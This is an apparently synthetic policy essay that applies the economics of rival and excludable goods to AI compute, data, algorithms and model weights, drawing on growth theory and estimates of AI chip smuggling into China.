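# Which Parts of the AI Stack Can Be Governed as Rival, Excludable Goods

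## Rivalry, excludability and the parts of the AI stack

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others at the same time. It is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, by technology or by law, at a cost worth paying. A sandwich is rival and excludable, and the light from a street lamp is neither. The classification comes from public finance, the branch of economics that studies what governments should pay for and how.

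Classifying goods by rivalry and excludability has become useful for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now try to influence who can build and run advanced AI systems, mostly by controlling what developers need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes export controls on advanced chips, public money for chip production, and subsidised computing power for people outside the large technology companies. These measures all work through hardware. Controls on data, research methods or finished models face a different problem because anyone who has these things can copy them.

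### Two tests and four kinds of good

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described a "collective consumption good", where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally cannot eat a grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but her enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing away from him. In 1959 Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, proposed a different test based on whether a supplier can stop people from using the good. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

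In the usual history, as told by Cole and McGinnis in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, Samuelson separated private goods from public ones, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. The record is slightly more complicated. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Musgrave first defined public goods by both rivalry and excludability in 1969, and Musgrave and Musgrave first drew the familiar two-by-two table in 1973. The Ostroms' lasting contribution was to define the common-pool cell precisely and to treat both properties as matters of degree, where earlier writers had tended to treat them as present or absent.

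| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a coat; an AI chip | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea; capacity on a free server that runs an AI model for all comers |
| Nonrival | Club good: a film in a cinema; paid access to an AI model | Public good: street lighting; a published paper on how to train models |

The fishery is the clearest common-pool case because, as Cole and McGinnis explain, caught fish are easy to tell apart from fish still swimming. Fish become someone's property only when they are caught, so each fisher has a reason to catch more than the stock can sustain.

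AI offers few good examples of common-pool goods. A free server with no log-in comes close, since each request slows down the others and the operator cannot turn heavy users away. But the operator could quickly add a log-in, so the server is a common-pool good only while the operator chooses to leave it open. Public test questions for AI models are another candidate, because a developer who trains on them spoils them as a test for everyone else.

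Paid access to a model fits the category of club goods better. The provider can refuse anyone without an account, and one customer's use does not reduce what is available to others until the servers reach capacity.

Excludability determines whether a seller can charge for a good, because few people pay for what they can get free. Rivalry affects how to count the good's benefits. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally. Neither would gain by paying for it alone, but it is worth building because both can listen to the same broadcast, so their benefits add up to 200. What a sandwich is worth to each of them can't be added this way, because whatever one eats, the other can't.

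### Why the two properties come apart

Whether a good is rival depends mostly on the nature of the good itself. A chip performs a finite number of operations per second, and no law can give the same operations to two programs. Ten thousand people can use copies of the same file without interfering with one another. Paul Romer relied on this property in his theory of economic growth, which centers on ideas that any number of people can use at once.

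Excludability depends much more on circumstances than rivalry does. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to radio broadcasts, but digital technology has made it practical to exclude people who don't pay. A car is a private good partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. If locks became very expensive or the state stopped prosecuting theft, it would be hard to exclude people from using a car, even though the car itself had not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that someone can get over any fence. A fence makes trespassing harder and signals that the owner objects, but keeping people out also depends on legal enforcement.

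Excludability also depends on the owner's plans. Some economists have suggested that goods become public because governments supply them, since private firms have no reason to invent ways of excluding people from something the state provides free. Similarly, a research group that plans to publish everything should have little reason to spend money on security in the meantime.

Information can also stop being excludable abruptly. A company may guard a dataset for five years and then post it on a public website, and within a day strangers have copies that the company cannot recall. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Once people have downloaded a paper, they can reshare it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove their copies. Their historical example is RSA, an encryption method that the United States government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.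 Tools such as intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law limit unwanted copying, but they work imperfectly and are much less effective across borders.

A nonrival good can still be excludable. A model that has never left its developer's servers is nonrival from the moment training ends, yet the developer may keep outsiders away from it for years. Sastry and colleagues infer too quickly from one property to the other when they describe data, algorithms and trained models as nonrival, easily shared goods and conclude that they are "inherently difficult to control". Nonrivalry instead changes the consequences of failing to keep outsiders away.

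Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020) argue in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* that a good's type is not fixed, and that a binary classification is therefore a poor guide to policy. This is plainly right for excludability, and it is a good reason to ask what currently keeps people out of any given part of AI, and at whose expense.

The complaint has some force for rivalry as well. A cinema is nonrival until one viewer blocks another's view, and a lighthouse serves every ship equally until the sea lane gets crowded. Similarly, a model file never runs short, but once the model is offered as a service, the machines that answer requests can. Rivalry concerns the use of a thing, which is different from profiting by being the only one who has it. If a competitor obtains a company's secret model, the company can go on running the model exactly as before, though it may lose its lead, which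 can be a very large loss. The model therefore remains nonrival, even if there are good reasons to guard it.

### What the AI stack consists of

The AI stack is the set of inputs and outputs of AI development. Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs (compute, data and algorithms) and add the people who use them.

Compute is computing power, which for advanced AI comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in large data centres. Data is the material a model learns from. Much of it is text and images from the internet, but it also includes examples and ratings that companies pay people to produce. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a capable model, including the model's design and the source code that trains it. Developers also have practical knowledge that isn't in any paper or code file, such as which settings tend to fail at large scale. Training know-how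 means this knowledge together with the methods and the code. Talent means the researchers and engineers themselves.

The main product of all this is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that, stored as a file, make up a trained model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report for the United Nations University by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), defines a model slightly more fully, as the weights, the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) and the code needed to run it. It uses the term "AI system" only when further components, such as a user interface, have been added. Most customers never handle the weights but buy access, which means they send requests to a model on somebody else's machines and receive the answers.

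Training a model and running it have very different requirements. Before training, developers choose the model's design, the dataset and the number of times the model will go through it. Chips then process the data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Further training usually follows, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples or training on people's judgements of the model's answers. When someone later runs the model, the chips use the weights to compute a response to each request, usually without changing them. An operator can run as many copies of the model as the available chips can support.

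A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building that is hard to hide. Running a single copy of the finished model takes relatively little hardware and power, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find out which computers are doing so. This is one of their main arguments for regulating development as well as use, because there may be no practical way to locate the copies of a dangerous model once it is in circulation.

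The parts of the AI stack differ in rivalry and excludability. Chips are private goods, both rival and excludable. Talent is also rival, since an engineer cannot work full time for two companies, but no employer owns an engineer, so exclusion works through contracts, salaries and visas. Data, training know-how and weights are nonrival. They are excludable while their holders keep them secret, and become public goods, or nearly so, once they are leaked or published.

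The classification also depends on exactly what is being classified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which anyone who understands it can use, from a particular steam engine, which only one owner can have. A chip's design and the chip itself differ in the same way. Calling "compute" a private good describes only the hardware and leaves open how well a chip designer can protect the design.

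### One set of ratings

Sastry and colleagues compare parts of the stack by rating four inputs and one output on four properties that affect whether a government could regulate them. Detectability is how easily an outsider can notice a part, and quantifiability is how easily it can be measured. Supply concentration is how far a few suppliers dominate.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
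|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is the only column with "high" throughout. Anyone who wants to use AI chips must own them or rent time on them, and whoever physically holds the chips can cut off a user by changing the network settings or, if necessary, unplugging the hardware. Chips can be counted, and their specifications are published. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

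Talent rates low on quantifiability because measures such as citation counts poorly capture what a researcher can do. Sastry and colleagues add that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may govern people as if they were an input.

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They date from February 2024, and Sastry and colleagues think the concentration of the chip supply chain could change. The case for compute would hold even if some individual ratings were disputed, because the physical facts behind it are not in much doubt, but the ratings in the middle of the table are less secure.

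The clearest example is data, which is rated "medium" for excludability. The accompanying discussion treats data and algorithms alike, saying that both can stay private before publication but have low excludability and are difficult to control afterward, so it is odd that algorithms are rated "low". The reason may be that people who change jobs can take a method with them in their heads, but not a dataset of many terabytes. More probably, "medium" is a sort of average. A hospital's patient records behind a well-run access system are highly excludable, while a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded is hardly excludable at all, and few datasets stay in between for long. The rating for trained models has the same weakness, since it covers both weights that a company keeps to itself and open weights that anyone may download. A policymaker can therefore judge excludability better from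 a particular file's history than from its category.

### What a leak costs

Rivalry has no row of its own in the ratings. It deserves one, because it determines how much damage follows when exclusion fails.

When smugglers divert AI chips, the loss is proportional to the failure to stop them. If they divert 3% of a country's million chips, the buyers get 30,000 and the country keeps 970,000. If the buyers want another 30,000, the smugglers must find another supplier and take the same risks again.

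If a thief copies a model's weights once, both the thief and the developer have the whole model, and the developer may not notice the theft. The thief can then make more copies at almost no cost and give them to people who could never have broken in themselves. Keeping 97% of the developer's copies perfectly secure would not prevent this if the thief copied one of the others.

The difference grows with the number of holders. Suppose 100 organisations each hold an equal share of the chips, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of losing its whole share. The expected loss is 1% of the stock, however many organisations hold equal shares. Now suppose each of the 100 holds a copy of the same file and has a 1% chance of leaking it that year, and that the risks are independent. If p is the chance that one holder fails and n is the number of holders, the chance that nobody fails is (1 − p)^n.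 Here that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that the file leaks within the year, even with security that would have been adequate for the chips. To bring that risk down to 3%, each organisation would have to cut its chance of failure to roughly one in 3,300.

Imperfect exclusion can therefore still mostly work for rival goods, but for nonrival goods exclusion must be nearly perfect for as long as keeping them from others matters. Rival goods are also easier to recover. Sastry and colleagues note that once hackers are detected in a computing cluster, the owner can easily expel them and use the chips again. An owner has no equivalent way to take back a file that someone has copied.

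The rule compares shares, and a small share of a large stock may still be a lot. The 30,000 diverted chips in the example fall within the "tens of thousands" that Sastry and colleagues give as typical for training and deploying advanced models, so a control that stops 97% of diversion could still leave enough chips for one serious project. A regulator who worries about total capacity may accept that figure, but one who worries about a single dangerous training run should not.

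However, a leaked file is often worth less than everything its owner has. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the next model, and may not get the know-how to build it. Where the field moves quickly, security that fails after a year is still useful because it delayed the leak. Some leaks are also partial, as when a departing employee remembers the outline of a method but forgets the details. The need for near-perfect exclusion applies fully to things that can be copied exactly and stay useful, and weights are closer to this than know-how is.

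A file also needs a machine to run on. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues that an openly licensed AI system can remain out of reach for most people, because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise needed to operate it are concentrated elsewhere. He is describing unequal access, but the same constraint applies to people who steal model weights. With a few chips, they can run a few copies, which may be enough to do harm if even a few copies are dangerous. To serve millions of users or run a very large number of copies at once, they would need a great many chips, which are rival goods.

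## What growth theory says about inputs that can be copied

Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why incomes rise over the long run, has a standard way to describe production that combines copyable inputs, such as model weights, with scarce ones, such as chips. Romer (1990) used it in *Endogenous Technological Change* to ask who pays for new ideas in a market economy. The answer also explains why a company that has spent heavily on an AI model has reason to keep the weights to itself.

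### Doubling the factory without doubling the design

Romer assumes that better instructions for combining raw materials drive economic growth, that people improve those instructions largely because they expect to profit, and that the instructions are nonrival.

Let A stand for ideas, X for the complete list of rival inputs, and F(A, X) for the output they produce together. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers it then makes 100,000 drives a year, which is 2 million megabytes of storage. To double its output, the firm can build an identical factory and hire another 100 workers. It doesn't have to design the drive again, because both factories can work from the same design. For any multiple λ, therefore:

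F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Now suppose the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Two factories would then produce 6 million megabytes, three times the original output. As long as better ideas are useful at all, doubling both the ideas and the rival inputs more than doubles output. For any λ above 1:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

Second factories may often do worse than first ones, for instance because the best site is already taken. In that case the site belongs on the list X, and the firm has not doubled everything on it.

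The same reasoning applies to a trained AI model, with the weights as A and the chips, electricity and buildings as X. Twice as many servers can answer twice as many requests, and nobody has to train the model again.

### Why nothing is left to pay for ideas

In a perfectly competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, which is the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. The trouble for ideas follows from the first equation above. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ, and then setting λ equal to 1, gives a case of Euler's theorem:

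X · ∂F/∂X = F(A, X)

The left side is the total paid to rival inputs, summed over all of them, when each earns its marginal product. The right side is the firm's entire output. The workers and factory owners therefore receive all of it, leaving nothing to pay whoever produced the design.

For example, a disk drive maker that paid for each input at its marginal product would owe twice what it makes. Suppose it makes 100,000 drives that hold 20 megabytes each, for a total output of 2 million megabytes. One more drive would add 20 megabytes, so paying for the capacity to make 100,000 drives at that rate would use up the entire output. Adding one megabyte to the design would add 100,000 megabytes of output, so paying for the design's 20 megabytes at that rate would take another 2 million.

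Someone must therefore pay for ideas in another way, and Romer finds two ways in earlier growth theory. Karl Shell's models of the 1960s had the government pay for technology. Kenneth Arrow treated knowledge as a by-product that firms gain as they install new equipment and learn to use it. Romer objected that by-product theories leave no room for firms that do research on purpose. He proposed instead that inventors have some market power and charge more than it costs to make one more unit.

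AI has examples of all three. Companies sell access to their models at a markup, governments fund university research, and a firm that builds a model for its own products and then gives it away comes close to Arrow's case.

### A model that costs $1 billion

Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 to run for every million tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes). If the developer charges $2 per million tokens, it covers only the running cost and loses the whole $1 billion, however many customers it serves. If it charges $3, it earns $1 more than the running cost on every million tokens and breaks even after 10^15 tokens.

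The developer can charge $3 only while nobody else offers the same model. Someone who got the weights for nothing could sell at $2.10 and still make money, and competition among such sellers would push the price towards $2. If the weights leaked when the developer had sold half of its 10^15 tokens, it would have recovered $500 million and might never recover the rest. This loss could occur even if nobody misused the weights.

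Customers would gain from the lower price, however. At $3 per million tokens, a student who values a million tokens at $2.50 doesn't buy them, although serving the student would cost only $2. Suppose customers would buy 1.4 × 10^15 tokens at $2 but only 10^15 at $3, with demand falling evenly in between. The higher price then prevents 400 million purchases of a million tokens each. Those purchases would have been worth an average of 50 cents more than they cost to serve, so the markup loses $200 million in net benefit.

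Excluding people who don't pay for access brings in the money to build a model, but it also turns away some who would have covered the cost of serving them. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, traces this trade-off to a 1962 paper in which Arrow observed that information should be free, because passing it on costs nothing, but that a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it.

A government could avoid the markup by paying the $1 billion itself and letting everyone buy at $2. But it would have to raise the money through taxes, which have costs of their own, and decide in advance which models were worth building.

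A seller can also reduce the waste by charging different customers different prices. Romer rules this out by assuming that sellers cannot monitor how buyers use a product. That assumption fits AI poorly, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can meter each customer's use and offer cheaper plans to people who would not pay the full price.

### Growth from a shared stock of ideas

In Romer's theory, ideas also help researchers find more ideas. A patent stops rivals from selling an invention, but they are free to read the patent and learn from it, so Romer calls ideas partially excludable. Inventors earn nothing when later researchers learn from their inventions, which is one reason the market puts too little skilled labour into research.

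Romer also assumed that a constant number of researchers would make the stock of ideas grow at a constant rate. Jones, who had proposed a different equation in 1995, reviews the evidence against this. The number of researchers has risen greatly over the decades, while productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, so each researcher now contributes less to growth. The typical estimate is that research productivity falls by about 5% a year. His version of the theory allows for this:

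growth rate of A = θR / A^β

Here R is the number of researchers, θ is a constant for how productive they are, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Romer's assumption is the case where β is zero. If β is positive, A can keep growing at a steady rate only if R grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run the growth rate of ideas equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because research still drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth and not on policies such as research subsidies.

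Those policies can still change the level of knowledge. The equation implies that permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/β). Jones cites estimates of β of about 3 for the whole economy (an eventual gain of 26%), 1 for individual firms (100%) and 1/4 for semiconductors (1,500%).

The knowledge available to a country or a laboratory depends on how many people add to the stock it draws on. Luxembourg can be rich with few researchers of its own because ideas cross borders. If ten equally large AI laboratories learned nothing from one another, each would eventually have only a fraction of the knowledge that all their researchers could have built up together. That fraction would be a tenth with β equal to 1, and a little under half with β equal to 3. Real laboratories read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so the actual loss must be smaller.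 Secrecy still withholds ideas from other researchers as well as from competitors, a drawback that patents largely avoid because they publish the idea.

### Costly learning, secrecy and head starts

Critics of the theory point out that ideas are rarely free to use. A firm with the plans for a chip factory but no experienced engineers cannot make chips, and learning how may cost nearly as much as inventing the process. Jones answers that trained people are one more rival input. A second factory needs its own engineers, who cost money to train, but the replication argument still holds because they don't have to invent the process again.

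Imitation does become less of a threat when learning is expensive. If a rival would have to spend $300 million to learn how to build an equivalent of the $1 billion model, the original developer can probably earn at least $300 million above its running costs before competing becomes worthwhile. Those earnings help pay for know-how that takes years to absorb. Expensive learning does little to protect model weights, because a thief can run them without understanding how they were trained.

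The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reject the concept of nonrival ideas altogether, as Vollrath (2015) recounts in *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?* Their position is hard to accept for anything stored as a file. Romer concedes that a design is always stored on some paper or disk, but copying it costs very little compared with creating it, and his conclusions depend only on that difference.

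Another objection is that firms can profit from ideas without legal protection. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each method of protection had worked. In most industries they relied least on patents and most on secrecy and lead time (getting to market first). Cohen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Edwin Mansfield, who found that most firms in most industries would have innovated about as much without patents, with pharmaceuticals the clear exception.

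The survey counts every innovation equally, so a method that protects a few very valuable ones scores low. It also misses research that nobody started for lack of protection, because it covers only existing laboratories.

Even taken at face value, these findings weaken the case for patents much more than Romer's argument. His argument requires that firms be able to charge more than marginal cost. A patent can make that possible, but so can a secret kept on a locked server, or a head start of a few months until rivals catch up.

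How long the lead lasts does matter. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model, from August to December 2025, the company's products brought in about $6 billion in revenue and the compute to run them cost about $4 billion. The gross profit was therefore about $2 billion, a margin close to the one in the example above, where the developer charges $3 for something that costs $2. But OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

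The comparison is rough because research spending cannot be cleanly assigned to one model, and some of what OpenAI learned will have helped with later ones. Still, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months, and leaked weights did not cause OpenAI's difficulty. A developer with excellent security can still fail to recover its costs if competitors build something better.

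### Compute as the rival input to AI research

Several economists have recently adapted Jones's equation to AI research, with compute as the rival input. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple derivation from a slightly fuller version of the equation:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A increases, δ is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns compute into research. If A stands for that efficiency, R equals C × A, and the equation becomes:

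dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating even without new chips, because each software improvement lets the existing chips do more research. Taken literally, the model implies that A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts this because each round of improvement takes time, and A can reach infinity by that date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

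Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that AI can already do all the research. With compute and human staff fixed, progress then accelerates only if both the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the research it produces per unit of compute improve fast enough. He expresses each improvement as a return, the number of times the quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both returns must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks, measured by how far it relaxes the human bottleneck, and 1.07 for research per unit of compute. The uncertainty is wide, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations.

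This figure covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. AI research also needs compute for experiments, and if a shortage of it slows research, the true chance is lower. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace research compute by looking at how four AI companies changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic version, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

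They had only 27 observations and, for lack of data, assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate is especially fragile.

Models of the wider economy also give different results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce runaway growth within six years. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to raise output by only 4% by 2040, because the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest.

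How well governments can control AI through hardware depends a lot on which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is more accurate. If research needs large experiments in fixed proportion to labour, limits on chips also limit research, even for a group that can run many AI researchers. But if labour can replace compute, good researchers can make up for some of the missing chips.

A leaked method for using chips more efficiently is worth most to whoever has the most chips. If the method doubles the useful work of every chip, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 100,000 more, and a group with 1,000 gains the equivalent of 1,000 more. The company still has a hundred times as much computing power, but the smaller group may now be able to carry out a project that was previously beyond it.

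## Computing power: scarce hardware, smuggling and rental

Chips are the clearest private good in the AI stack. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a unit for comparing AI chips, performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If the chips reach 40% of that speed in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations occupies 100,000 H100s for about a month, or 50,000 for about two months, and nobody else can use them during that time.

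Chips are also bulky once they are installed in servers, so an inspector can visit a data center and count them. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws around 10 kilowatts, so a building with 100,000 chips holds 12,500 servers and needs enough electricity for a small city.

However, people can use a chip without owning it. A chip lasts for years, but any computing time that goes unused is lost. The owner can sell the chip, or keep it and sell computing time to customers anywhere with an internet connection. Until November 2026, US export controls mostly governed where chips went and who bought them, and largely did not restrict the sale of computing time.

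### Where someone can refuse supply

An AI chip passes through many hands before anyone trains a model on it, and at each stage a company or a government can stop it from going further.

| Stage | Who controls it | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML and other equipment makers | Machines, spare parts, servicing |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei | Sales to a customer or a country |
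| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Production for an unknown designer |
| Memory and packaging | Memory makers, packaging firms | Fast memory, final assembly of the chip |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and others | Orders from doubtful buyers |
| Export | Governments | A licence |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, landlords | Accounts, floor space, power |

The companies in the first few rows have few competitors and know their customers. A fabricator also sees the design before production begins, so it can probably tell if a supposed phone chip is really an AI chip. US rules of January 2025 make use of this. They presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is meant for data centres unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the later revision.

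Control over servers weakens as they move down the supply chain. After a server leaves the assembler, it may pass through a distributor, a cloud company and a broker, each of which profits by selling it on.

### How many chips smugglers have moved into China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

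Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's stock, or roughly what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways: by how many left lawful supply chains and by how many reached Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. These covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases made up nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seems to have imported about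 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

Epoch AI reduced these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers openly, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI, following an earlier study, uses a range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With 75 dealers, that range gives a total of 15,000 to 900,000 chips. After adding chips that bypass the dealers, Epoch AI estimated a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range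 from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

A computer simulation combined the two methods by repeatedly drawing a value for every uncertain quantity and averaging the results, with more weight on diversion. Epoch AI notes that the averaging narrows the range and raises the median. The combined figure therefore looks somewhat more precise than the evidence justifies.

Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that reporters or investigators have discovered. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. These totals nearly match Epoch AI's range for diversion.

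Epoch AI's central value for the detection rate is 25%, based partly on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to discover chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The two big cases also show that a few large operations can make up much of the trade. A single undiscovered operation on the scale alleged at Supermicro would add about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

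Two earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for 2024 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, extended it to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
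| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the gap comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI counts 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that more of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's approach to resale, including its range for sales per dealer.

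Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian authorities than from Chinese ones. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons too, such as goods changing destination in transit.

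*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a more recent and higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. If many of the chips are newer models, which do more work per watt, the total in H100-equivalents would be higher. The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include almost a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's does not.

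Prices show that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, and buyers would not pay that premium if they could easily get the chips another way. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a black-market rack of B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, cost $2.8 million by November 2026.

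### Megaspeed and enforcement by sellers

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. Three weeks later a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws this chronology from *New York Times* reporting.

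Megaspeed had no customers at that point and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba had committed to becoming its main customer, and Megaspeed used that commitment to raise billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. These possibly included Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker blacklisted by the US government. Companies could lawfully sell to Aivres without a licence because US export controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he had not known of any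 diversion by Megaspeed at the time, and that he could not be held accountable for his customers' sales.

McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure that illustrates the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. His point about enforcement makes economic sense, because a chip company earns the same from a chip that ends up in Shenzhen as from one that stays in Malaysia, while any harm to US security falls on other people. A seller that refuses a customer also stops only its own sales. A government could count chips across all sellers and data centres, which is what McGuire wants investigators to do now.

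Investigators have yet to determine whether Nvidia knew what Megaspeed was, and Epoch AI's simulation allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. There are also other kinds of routes besides Megaspeed. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips that Chinese universities acquired, and others that passed through Southeast Asia on their way to China.

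### Renting chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing any. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In his example, a customer in Shenzhen logs in to use chips that are held in Johor, in southern Malaysia, in full compliance with the rules.

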